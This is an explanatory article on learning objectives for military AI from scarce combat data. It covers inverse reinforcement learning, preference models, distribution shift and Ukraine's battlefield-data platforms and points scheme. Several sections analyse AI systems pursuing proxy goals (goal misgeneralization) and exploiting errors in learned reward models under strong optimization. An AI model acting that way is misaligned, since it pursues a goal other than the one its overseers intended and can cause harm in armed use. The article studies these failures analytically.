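# Learned military objectives under scarce combat data: simulation-trained rewards and distribution shift

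## How an objective is learned from examples and how new conditions break it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns its objective from human examples or judgements instead of having it fully specified by a programmer. It appeals to military researchers because the aims of a commander or pilot are hard to express as a formula, but people who hold those aims can show what they would do or pick the better of two plans. Records of real combat decisions are scarce, so most examples come from simulators, exercises and written scenarios, and the system may have to act in conditions that none of them contained. Whether the learned objective still holds in those conditions depends on how the system learned it, what has changed, and which part of the system fails.

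### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work rests on reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the program that makes the choices) acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. For an uncrewed aircraft that fetches wounded soldiers from a front line, the state is everything that matters for its next choice, including its position and fuel, the location and condition of the casualties, and the positions of known enemy radars. An action is a move it can make, such as flying to a pickup point or waiting. A policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, such as 10 points for each casualty delivered alive and minus 1 for each time step within range of an enemy radar. The return is the total reward over a whole mission, and training adjusts the policy to make the return, rather than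 any single reward, as large as possible.

Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, give the usual mathematical form, the Markov decision process. It has five parts: the states S, the actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, the reward function R, and a discount factor γ that sets how much immediate rewards count relative to later ones. With a discount, the return is

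r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the aircraft can choose between two routes to one casualty. The direct route passes a radar at steps 1 and 2 and delivers the casualty at step 3, for a return of −0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29, or 5.58. The long route avoids the radar and delivers at step 6, for a lower return of 5.31. If the penalty for radar exposure is 2 points instead of 1, and the aircraft, map and enemy stay the same, the direct route's return falls to 3.87 and the long route becomes the better choice. Somebody has to set that penalty by judging how much risk a faster rescue is worth.

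### Where the objective comes from

Designers usually start by writing the reward by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a rough formula is enough for many tasks, while others take much trial and error because several aims conflict. In air combat, according to Gorton and colleagues, the aims of a close-range dogfight (shoot down the other aircraft, avoid being shot) are fairly easy to write as a reward function. A pilot on a wider mission also has to weigh the use of resources, the chance that the aircraft's own sensors will give it away, and risk in general, and the weights depend on the mission. Some researchers keep a separate reward for each aim and let the agent learn to balance them, but someone still has to define a good balance.

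A designer can also use the score that a simulator already keeps, such as aircraft lost, targets hit and time taken, as the reward. This is convenient, and simulators dominate the field. Gorton and colleagues catalogue 24 groups of air combat studies, and class 19 as reinforcement learning and only two as imitation of demonstrated behaviour. No more than three groups used the same simulator, and many built their own. A simulator's score is still a hand-written reward, but the simulator's builders wrote it, perhaps for another purpose.

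People who cannot write the rule can often still do the job, in which case demonstrating it is easier. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the choices a person made in them. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the methods that use such recordings into behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning treats the person's choice in each recorded situation as correct and trains a policy to reproduce it, without using a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that would explain the choices, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward.

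A well-known weakness of cloning is that small errors can compound. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the system can drift far from anything in the recordings. The DAgger algorithm, which Gorton and colleagues describe, has the expert choose actions for the states the copy reached, then retrains the copy on the enlarged dataset. This requires an available expert and a way to put the expert in those states, which for most military tasks means a simulator.

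The simplest assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that the reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …. The designer chooses each feature φ, a quantity such as casualties delivered or minutes under radar, and the algorithm estimates the weights w from the data. In an early and much-cited application, researchers inferred how an expert helicopter operator weighted 24 features and used that reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

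The main argument for learning a reward function instead of a policy is that the reward function still applies when conditions change. Arora and Doshi take this argument from Stuart Russell, one of the originators of the method. A policy fits one environment, and even a small change in how noisy the results of actions are can make it useless. A reward function describes what the person wants, so at most it has to be extended to new states. For example, a stronger headwind changes the evacuation aircraft's best route but not the value of delivering a casualty.

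That seems right for the true reward, but an estimated reward inherits the limits of its data, and many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Checking how close the estimated numbers are to the true ones is not enough, since two rewards that agree almost everywhere can still produce very different conduct. Arora and Doshi recommend training a policy on the estimated reward, then using the true reward to measure how much worse it does than the expert's policy. A closely related measure, the shortfall against the best available policy, is called regret. Both measures require the true reward, so researchers can calculate them on test problems but hardly ever in the field.

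Somebody who can neither write the rule nor fly the aircraft may still be able to tell which of two flights went better. Preference-based reward learning starts from such rankings. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard treatment, written for the answers of language models but general in form. Let x be a situation, y₊ the run or plan that a judge preferred, and y₋ the one the judge rejected. A reward model r gives each of them a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons, takes the probability of the judge's choice to be σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss

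L = − average over ranked pairs of log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

The formula assigns a loss to every pair of plans. The loss is large when the reward model scored the rejected plan above the preferred one, and small when it scored the preferred plan much higher. Equal scores imply a probability of one half that the preferred plan is chosen, and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred plan scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

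The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for one situation leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 8 means nothing by itself. This is harmless if the system only picks among plans for the situation it is already in. It matters more when the system's actions determine which situation comes next, because a judge who has only compared options within one situation has given no information about which situation is better. Comparing whole missions from a common start avoids part of the problem.

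The choice of rejected plans also matters. Zhao warns that if all of them were obviously bad, the model learns only coarse distinctions. A reward model that has learned to tell a competent evacuation plan from an absurd one may not reliably rank two competent ones. The labels also reflect the judges' fatigue, differing expertise and real disagreements about values, which a single number per plan hides.

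### Why so few of the examples come from war

All of these methods work better with many examples, but few are available from war. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that the shortage of combat data may limit what an AI system can analyse or predict in combat. It adds that the existing data are biased because sensors cover some things and miss others, enemies deceive, and commanders struggle to get accurate information even about their own forces. Human behaviour is even harder to record because observers see it only indirectly.

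Secrecy further reduces the supply of data. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes the available military image datasets as often small and sensitive, with rare events and restricted equipment in many scenes. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that good labelled data from fighter training missions would make imitation learning more viable, and sets out a plan to make unclassified recordings from crewed F-16 flights more available. The plan suggests that even peacetime flight recordings were hard for researchers to obtain.

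Even a complete and open archive of battles would record only what followed from the choices commanders made, not what would have followed from other choices. Ranking two ways of handling the same situation requires both outcomes. In a simulator, an analyst can restore the opening position, change one decision and run the engagement again, as often as the computing budget allows, and then give the judge a pair of runs that differ in that one decision.

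*Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making* (2025) reports an exercise that researchers ran with the United States Army. Participants planned evacuations in scenarios set in Europe and the Pacific, with realistic limits on how many patients each vehicle or aircraft could carry and curves for how quickly the wounded died. They kept to the main doctrinal principles but also made common real-world mistakes, such as relying too much on air power. Instructors could usefully discuss this mistake afterwards, but it poses a problem for reward learning. Arora and Doshi explain that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the observed person is acting optimally. An algorithm built on that assumption would treat the overuse of aircraft as intended and infer a reward that favours them.

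Simulators introduce their own bias. Gorton and colleagues note that researchers prefer lightweight simulators because deep learning needs so much experience. These simulators can generate many examples, but they leave things out, so the examples are less like the conditions the system will face in use.

### Four ways in which conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. When a system is trained in a simulator and used in the real world, the resulting change in behaviour or performance is called the sim-to-real gap. Zhao writes the expected error in use as the expected error under training conditions plus a second term that accounts for the change in conditions. Classical statistical guarantees cover ordinary sampling error under the training conditions but not this second term, which more examples of the same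 kind may not reduce. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes shift as often inevitable because the real world contains interfering people and machines, worn parts and other things that controlled training does not.

In military use it helps to separate four kinds of shift, since they call for different evidence and different repairs.

A system's sensor input can change while the world stays the same, for example because of dust, jamming, a replacement camera or a decoy. Such a change can make the system fail completely. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) flipped a trained agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck. An enemy has good reason to cause this kind of shift deliberately.

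Physical dynamics, the way actions turn into results, can change. The evacuation aircraft might carry a heavier load, fly in thinner air or have a damaged rotor. According to Gorton and colleagues, agents have trouble even moving between simulators, because the new simulator must supply the inputs the agent relies on and accept its commands, and the original simulator must have modelled flight well enough to capture the dynamics that matter in the new one. A common defence is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that real conditions fall within the range the agent has already seen. Most of the studies in their survey do a little of this by randomizing starting positions or velocities. They also judge it infeasible to implement, or even predict, every possible condition, and they are writing about pilot training, which is much more predictable than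 war.

The adversary's behaviour can change, which mathematically looks like a change in dynamics, since the result of an action depends on how the enemy responds. Gorton and colleagues point out that when several agents learn together, each has to adapt to others whose behaviour keeps changing. A change in the adversary is worse in practice than a change in weather, because an opponent who finds a situation that the aircraft handles badly will try to bring it about again. How often a situation occurred in training is then a poor guide to how often it will occur in use.

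Finally, the objective itself can change, as when new rules of engagement forbid flight over a town or the mission switches from evacuating soldiers to evacuating civilians. The learned reward is then out of date, even if the sensors, the aircraft and the enemy's behavior have not changed. Russell's argument that rewards outlast policies does not apply here, because it assumes that the aims stay the same. Training on more data of the old kind would only reinforce the old objective. Someone has to notice that the orders have changed and give the system examples or a rule that reflects the new ones.

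### Three failures and a test

A system that did well in training and does badly in use may have failed in any of three ways.

The policy may fail to transfer to new conditions even if nothing is wrong with the objective. For example, an aircraft trained at sea level might overshoot its landing zones in the mountains and return empty. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization, meaning that the policy acts incompetently outside its training conditions.

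The learned reward may be wrong in new states. Suppose that in the exercises the fastest missions also saved the most people, so a reward model fitted to the judges' rankings learned to give high scores for speed. In a real battle with a long queue of wounded, the fastest missions are those that collect the lightly hurt soldiers nearest the base. The aircraft flies these missions expertly and the reward model scores them highly, but any medic would strongly object to them. This is close to reward misspecification, in which the training reward is itself wrong and pursuing it well gives bad results. Here, however, the judges' rankings did not reveal the error, because the scores matched the medics' opinion on the missions the judges saw.

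The remaining possibility is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward was correct in the training situations but the policy still learned a different goal. Suppose the reward correctly counted delivered casualties, but in every training scenario the casualties lay next to a smoke marker. A policy of flying to smoke would have earned the maximum reward. If someone sets off smoke in an empty field when the aircraft is in use, it flies there competently, past wounded soldiers in plain view. Reaching smoke is a proxy goal, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but not everywhere. The empty field is a distinguishing scenario, a situation in which the two goals lead to different results.

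In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) published the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization and gave two necessary conditions for it. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended reward in training but diverge from it later. They regard both conditions as weak and met by most real problems. They expect an agent to learn the proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback. Under their formal definition, a run that earns little reward counts as goal misgeneralization if it would be more probable coming from an agent that maximizes some reward function than from a mechanism with no aim.

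Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a small amount of further tuning would make it do the task well. Under their definition, the system's behaviour must fit a goal, but the system need not have a desire or represent the goal internally.

The three failures can be told apart by checking whether the system behaved competently on the failed run and, if it did, whether the training reward scores that run high or low. Incompetent behaviour means that the policy has not transferred. If the behaviour was competent and scores high, but informed people judge the run to be bad, the learned reward is wrong there. Competent behaviour with a low score means goal misgeneralization, because the reward still scores the run correctly and the policy is pursuing a different goal. To make this check,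 engineers have to keep the reward model and run it on what the system did in the field. A change of orders will usually show up as a wrong reward, since the old reward still gives high scores to behaviour that the new rules forbid.

The test is harder to apply in practice than in theory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says that goal misgeneralization is often hard to tell from a loss of capability, and rates the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization at that time as weak. Competence comes in degrees, so an aircraft that flies well but lands badly is hard to classify. The two failures can also occur together. A learned reward complicates the test further, because the same accidental correlation in the examples can mislead the reward model, the policy, or both.

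Distinguishing these failures is still worth the effort because they need different repairs. Better flying would fix the problem for the aircraft in the mountains, but it would make the other two more efficient at doing the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that if a system plans with a systematically biased reward model, a better model of the world can make the outcome worse. Langosco and colleagues suggest for a similar reason that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable system with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents. With an armed system, though, accidents can also be severe.

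### How optimization moves a system off its data

A learned reward adds another source of shift, which would arise even if the enemy, the weather and the orders stayed the same. The reward model learns from a particular set of runs by people or an earlier policy. Training then searches for behaviour that the reward model scores as highly as possible. This search tends to find behaviour unlike the original runs, and it favours unfamiliar behaviour that the reward model overrates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explicitly treats this problem as distribution shift, because the reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs but training applies it to a policy that moves further from that starting point with every update.

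*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of the learned reward, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable a plan really is, s is some feature that happened to be rewarded in the judges' data, and α is the weight on q. Suppose judges in an exercise leaned towards plans that used many aircraft, so s measures aircraft use, and α is 0.7. Plan A is good (q = 0.9) and uses few aircraft (s = 0.2), so it scores 0.69. Plan B is mediocre (q = 0.6) but uses aircraft for everything (s = 1), so it scores 0.72 and is chosen over the better plan.

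The effect of a small reward error depends on how hard the system optimizes. The usual safeguard is a penalty, with strength β, on departing from a reference policy that already behaves sensibly. Zhao proves that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each plan by e^(r/β), where r is the plan's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the reference policy was equally likely to choose A or B, and the reward model mistakenly scores B 0.03 higher, then with β at 1 the optimized policy chooses B about 3 percent more often than A. With β at 0.01, the system optimizes much harder, and the same error makes it choose B about twenty times as often as A.

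Consistent with this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023, in work summarized by *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that optimizing a language model against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower its performance as measured by a better one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the score from the reward model being optimized and the score from a reference model held out of training shows how far the policy is exploiting quirks instead of improving. The effect also appears without retraining the policy, when a program generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A planning tool that searches thousands of candidate courses of action for the best-scoring one does the same thing. These results come from text, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a military simulator,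 but the mechanism requires only an imperfect score and a strong search.

A large penalty keeps the system near behaviour that the judges have seen, but it also discourages new behaviour, which matters to military users. Gorton and colleagues list developing new tactics among the uses of learned air combat behaviour, and they see value in agents that explore with few restrictions for that purpose. However, no judge has ranked a tactic that nobody has flown before, so the reward model's score for it is an untested extrapolation.

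A system's success can also lead it into conditions its training data doesn't cover. Shah and colleagues describe agents that, by performing well, changed their environment until it no longer resembled the one they were trained in. If an evacuation aircraft clears the backlog of wounded in its first week, it will spend the second with few casualties waiting, a situation its training may have barely covered if most of the examples included a backlog.

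The natural remedy is to collect new judgements as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a substitute that reuses old judgements. It retrains the reward model after policy updates, giving more weight to old examples that the new policy would be likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. Reweighting cannot help when none of the old examples resemble the new behaviour, so someone has to judge that behaviour directly. A chatbot company can ask raters to compare the latest answers. A combat system's new behaviour usually exists only in the simulator, so new judgements can correct the reward for simulated events but cannot establish whether it holds outside the simulator.

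## Ukraine's battlefield archive and what combat and exercise records leave out

Ukraine is the largest exception to the shortage of combat data. Its forces have filmed the war with Russia with thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, and in 2026 the government began letting companies and allied states train AI models on part of the footage. The archive is nearly large enough to end a shortage of volume, but learning an objective requires records of decisions, and most of what Ukraine has made available so far is pictures of targets.

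### What Ukraine opened in 2026

In January Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, announced the Dataroom, a secure computing environment built with the American software company Palantir. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reported that only Ukrainian firms could use it, mainly because the data were sensitive. It first focused on Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the Dataroom holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets, collected by service members. The images cover different weather, times of day and sensors, and by June more than 100 firms had access to the Dataroom, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging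 Brave1 Dataroom*.

On 12 March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a platform on which allies could also train models. He spoke of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. RBC-Ukraine quotes him as wanting systems that go beyond recognition to analyse situations and help people make decisions.

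Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls this platform Avengers Labs, and the British government calls it Avengers AI Labs. The team that developed it also built DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to share intelligence, plan missions and record hits. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a dataset of 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets.

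Britain and Ukraine signed an agreement on access to the platform on 24 August. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* presents Britain as the first international partner to get access. That seems right for the platform but not for Ukrainian combat data in general, because Ukraine had announced in April that German partners would receive data from DELTA (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The agreement, the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, creates no legal obligations, and in it both sides promise to respect each other's sovereignty over their data.

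The terms followed on 25 September, when the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* invited proposals and offered access to up to 12 firms. The firms will work inside a locked platform and cannot download the data (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). The Ukrainian ministry also anonymises the material and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. By then, more than 30 Ukrainian firms were already training models there, and three of the resulting products were in use at the front, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Denmark joined on 18 November, also without direct access to the dataset (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation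 in defence AI*, 2026).

The British release gives a figure of over 6 million detections, and the Ukrainian ministry gives 5 million frames. Both figures can be right, because a frame is one still image and a detection is one object marked in an image. Neither is a count of decisions. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would last about 56 hours. If they came from the tens of thousands of flights that Fedorov mentioned, each flight contributed at most 500 frames on average, or 20 seconds of video.

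### Five things a decision record needs

To learn from Ukrainian strikes how much a good drone crew values one target over another, an engineer needs to know, for each strike, the situation as the crew saw it, the crew's options, its choice, its goal, and the result.

The images show what the camera saw, which is much of what a drone pilot sees, but a crew also has a map, radio traffic, reports from other drones, a battery level and a count of remaining munitions. DELTA brings much of this together, so Ukraine probably holds a fuller record than the one it shares on Avengers Labs. Some allies may get closer to that fuller record. Інше ТВ's *Україна представила свій бойовий технологічний досвід на NATO Edge 26* (2026) reported in November that Germany and Norway had agreed with Ukraine on access to DELTA itself. Anonymising the data could also remove information the crew took into account,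 such as its location or the unit next to it.

Strike records mostly omit the options crews had, and this omission can reverse what an algorithm learns. A common model in inverse reinforcement learning sets the odds of choosing one option over another at e raised to the difference between their rewards. Suppose an imaginary archive lists 1,000 strikes, 800 on infantry positions and 200 on artillery pieces. If every crew could have hit either, crews preferred infantry by four to one, and the estimated reward for infantry is ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than for artillery. Now suppose instead that crews could choose between the two on only 250 flights, hitting artillery on 200 and infantry on 50, and that only infantry was within reach on the other 750. The list of strikes is the same, but crews who had a choice preferred artillery by four to one, so the estimated reward for artillery is about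 1.39 higher than for infantry.

Software that searched the full footage could help by finding some targets that crews flew past. But it would not find a target the crew knew about only from the map, or show that the crew could have saved the drone for the next day.

The choice is easier to recover when it ended in a strike. Continuous video shows where a drone went and what it hit, although isolated frames break up the sequence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also advertises that DELTA records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, and no exercise could match that number of recorded choices. Decisions to hold fire are harder to recover, because a crew that turns away when civilians are nearby, or when it isn't sure what it is looking at, adds nothing to a list of hits. A system would need those cases most to learn restraint.

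Footage doesn't show intent. One crew might fly past a truck to hit a bunker because its commander ordered it to. Another might do so because it believes the bunker holds the officer directing an attack, and a third might never have noticed the truck. The footage would be the same in all three cases, even though the first two crews had different reasons for choosing the bunker over the truck and the third never made that choice.

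Units often film the immediate outcome of a strike because the government rewards them for confirmed hits. The results the commander cared about, such as whether the assault stopped or the supply road stayed open, usually appear later and elsewhere, so drone footage of a burning vehicle is weak evidence of them.

These gaps matter little for training recognition systems, which is what the images were made for, because engineers need only pictures with correct labels, and the archive has many. The ministry says its own detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. The 70 percent figure deserves some caution, since the people who calculated it could count a missed target only if they found it some other way. Even so, a shared archive must make recognition much easier for firms that cannot collect combat footage themselves.

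In a weighted-sum reward, recognition helps measure the features, such as the number of artillery pieces in view, but not determine their weights. A perfect detector could identify two tanks and an ambulance, but its output would provide no basis for prioritizing one target over another or for sparing the ambulance.

Whether this is a serious limitation depends on what the buyer wants the system to do. In one common use the ministry describes, an operator supplies the objective by picking the target, and the drone steers itself through the final approach. In another, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and follows its mission logic, so somebody has to set the weights that determine what that logic favours. The British competition goes further, asking for target prioritisation as well as detection, and for groups of machines that change their own routes and priorities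 as conditions change. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for decision support as well as target identification. Prioritisation and decision support also require such weights.

### Learning from film alone

Defenders of the archive can fairly argue that the data need not state intent, because inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. The archive also doesn't need a log of the pilot's commands. Engineers can train a model on a small set of flights with recorded commands to guess the command from two successive images, then run it on footage without recorded commands.

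This has worked in at least one demanding setting, the computer game Minecraft. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used about 2,000 hours of play with recorded key presses to label some 70,000 hours of ordinary online video, then trained a policy to play from the labelled video. Ukraine also has plenty of suitable film. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of it to train drones. Continuous film on that scale is much closer to a set of demonstrations than 5 million separate frames are.

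The argument seems strong for flying skills, because the footage largely shows how a pilot approaches a moving vehicle or keeps it in view through smoke. It is much weaker for the choice of target. A Minecraft player sees the same screen that the video records, whereas a drone crew acts on orders and maps that are off camera. The usual assumption that the demonstrator chose well is also doubtful for crews who are tired, rushed and working through jamming. Because the footage omits the crew's options and orders, many different sets of weights would fit it about equally well, and more footage of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

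### The points scheme

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus system answers part of this objection because it assigns points, commonly called "eBaly" or e-points, to real results. According to Новинарня's *За збиття реактивних дронів військовим нараховуватимуть уп'ятеро більше бойових балів* (2026), units earn points for confirmed hits on Russian targets and for laying mines, delivering supplies, and carrying out evacuations and reconnaissance. They exchange the points for drones and other equipment in Brave1 Market, an online catalogue they enter through DELTA. UA.News' *Українським військовим нараховуватимуть у п'ять разів більше єБалів за знищення реактивних Шахедів* reports that units ordered and received more than 181,000 items through the system in 2026.

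The government changes the values often. According to press reports in 2025, killing an infantryman earned 6 points and later 12. In March 2026, *У 2026 році Міноборони покращило стимулювання захисників* (Литвин, 2026) reported that the ministry had added snipers and small air defence units to the scheme. The latest change, in early December, concerns the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which are Russian jet-powered attack drones. A unit that brings one down with small air defence weapons now earns five times as many points as it does for an ordinary piston-engine Shahed.

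In reinforcement learning terms, this is a hand-written reward function for a real war. A system trained to maximise points would have the ministry's point values as its objective and would not learn anyone's preferences. Officials set those values to influence crews, not to describe what each result is worth. They said the December change was meant to encourage units to use new weapons, such as fast interceptor drones and autonomous turrets, against targets that previously only aircraft could reliably shoot down. The fivefold award therefore partly rewards difficulty and trying new equipment.

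In a made-up example, an interceptor can chase only one of two drones, with a 60 percent chance of stopping a piston drone and a 15 percent chance of stopping a jet. If the piston drone is worth 1 unit and the jet 5, the expected score is 0.60 for the piston drone and 0.75 for the jet, so a system trained on points would chase the jet. If the two drones carry similar warheads and threaten similar places, that choice stops a quarter as many drones on average. A crew that knows why the award for a jet is high can ignore it when it makes no sense, but a policy trained only on the points has no information about the reason for them.

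People also exploit the points system. A soldier told the BBC in 2025 that units were wasting effort on disputes over who had made a hit, and that some crews attacked vehicles that were already out of action because doing so still earned points. One complaint doesn't show how common this was, but it is a clear case of a wrong reward, because the crews were competent and scored well, yet other soldiers thought the result was bad. Requiring confirmation also favours work that a camera can verify. Forcing the enemy to keep its vehicles hidden for a week may be worth more than destroying one, but it is much harder to film.

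An analyst could instead study how crews behave under the ministry's points table. But crews need the equipment they get for points, so some of their choices reflect the table. An algorithm that treated those choices as pure military judgement would partly reproduce the table and label it as the crews' values.

A better use of the scheme would be to study how crews respond when the points for a target change on a known date. This is probably the strongest argument that these records could support reward learning, because the response shows how crews weigh points against everything else. If an award rises fivefold and hardly anyone switches targets, then risk, orders or difficulty must matter a great deal. Economists similarly estimate preferences from price changes. The December change would be hard to interpret because Russia was shifting to jet drones during the same period, so crews would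 have met more of them anyway. Earlier changes may be easier to interpret. An analyst would still need to know which targets each crew could have attacked, and the ministry's descriptions of Avengers Labs mention neither that information nor the points.

### Laser-scored exercises

Armies run large exercises partly to examine decisions afterwards, so the records contain much of what combat footage lacks. The best-known instrumented site is the US Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, where visiting brigades fight mock battles against a resident opposing force. Weapons fire blanks and laser pulses that encode the type of weapon. Sensors on soldiers and vehicles detect the pulses, and equipment on the target uses the code to determine whether a hit counts as a kill. A central system logs positions, shots and kills. Observers accompany the units and lead a review after each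 battle of what happened and why.

For reward learning, the training centre's records capture intent far better than combat records do, because the staff wrote orders before the battle and the commander explained the main choices after it. Analysts can also reconstruct the options more easily, since they know where both sides were and what each commander believed at the time. Different brigades attempt similar missions over the same ground, so analysts can compare different choices in nearly the same situation, which is rarely possible in war. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, used the centre's records in the 1980s to study topics such as reconnaissance and friendly fire. Databases of historical battles, which analysts use mainly to check combat models, seldom contain this much detail. Written scenarios like those researchers give to medics record a choice even more clearly,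 but nobody has to carry it out.

The centre hosts roughly ten brigades a year. If each commander makes 20 major decisions during a visit, that gives about 200 examples a year, which is very few for most machine learning but perhaps enough to estimate the weights of a few well-chosen features.

The scoring also distorts what counts as a good choice. A bush can block a laser beam but not a bullet, so a soldier who hides behind one is safer in the exercise than in a war. An algorithm that learned from exercise casualties would come to treat bushes as protection from gunfire. Laser beams travel in straight lines, so artillery fire, which falls from above, needs a separate simulation or a ruling by an observer. Laser pulses also do little to make soldiers take cover, whereas real fire can stop an advance without hitting anybody.

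The absence of danger in exercises changes the choices crews make. In the evacuation example of the previous section, the aircraft took the direct route past an enemy radar when the penalty for exposure was 1 point per step and the long route when it was 2. A crew might fly as if the penalty were 1 in an exercise, where it risks only an embarrassing review, and as if it were 2 when facing real missiles. An algorithm trained on the exercise would then learn the lower penalty.

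The bolder weight isn't obviously wrong. Fear can make people more cautious than they or their commanders would want on reflection, and a calm choice in a desert exercise may be closer to what they would want. But exercises also encourage kinds of boldness that nobody would defend in war. Soldiers counted as killed return for the next battle, the fighting stops on a fixed date, and commanders may gamble because they are there to learn. To correct for the absence of danger, an engineer would need evidence of how large its effect is, which would require data on comparable decisions in combat.

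Terrain and opponent add another bias. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment has played the enemy at Fort Irwin since the 1990s, and it knows the valleys and passes far better than visiting units do. Officers who return have also learned what to expect there. A choice that works against this regiment on this ground might be sound in general or might work only there, and records from one site aren't enough to tell which. An algorithm could learn to value avoiding a certain kind of pass only because this opponent tends to set ambushes there. The regiment changes its equipment and tactics to imitate new enemies, which should reduce the problem, but commanders still face the army's idea of the enemy.

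### What goes unrecorded, and how quickly the rest ages

Combat records are free of these artificial conditions, but they are a biased sample of combat. Drone footage comes only from where commanders send drones, in weather that lets them fly. When jamming cuts the video link, the recording stops at the moment a crew most needs to decide well. Well-hidden targets appear less often than poorly hidden ones. A list of confirmed hits also leaves out failed attempts, so 50 hits from 60 attempts look the same as 50 from 500, and a method that wastes drones can look as good as one that saves them.

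The points scheme strengthens some of these effects. Units that score well can order more equipment, fly more and produce more data. Points data also now help to decide what the army buys, according to Главком's *Військовим збільшать винагороду в системі єБали за ураження реактивних дронів*. If a drone suits targets that earn many points, the ministry has reason to buy more of it, and later records will contain more of the strikes it does well. Some of this is sensible procurement, but it means that an objective learned from the records is based on choices whose frequency partly reflects earlier point values and purchases.

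Foreign users face a further selection effect because all the data come from one war. Britain wants proposals that suit both countries, and its release lists hunting submarines in the North Atlantic among the possible uses of drone swarms. The Ukrainian ministry's list of target types includes no vessels. One of the first British projects under the August agreement uses buried fibre-optic cable as a sensor to protect bases from hostile intelligence gathering and from protesters. Ukrainian data may well help such a sensor detect footsteps or vehicles, but a battlefield archive offers no useful guidance on how it should respond to a protester.

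The data also age because the adversary adapts. C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact* repeats a claim that drone designs in Ukraine evolve every six weeks, but the trade site gives no source, so the figure is only a rough indication. At that rate, about six generations would have passed between the Dataroom's announcement in January and the British terms in September. The Ukrainian ministry is right to add new data continuously, but the delay that protects soldiers also makes the newest data unavailable when it would be most useful.

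The jet drones are a well-documented case. In January, Ukraine's most urgent task for the Dataroom was to counter Shahed-type drones. Later in the year, according to РБК-Україна's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних "Шахедів"*, Russia began using jet-powered models on a large scale, and a Ukrainian air force spokesman said their speed and altitude made them harder to shoot down. Old images would still help a detector somewhat, but an interception policy that had learned the timing of slower drones would probably fail to transfer and miss the faster ones. The government also revised the points table, so a system trained on the old one would have been pursuing an outdated objective even if it flew perfectly.

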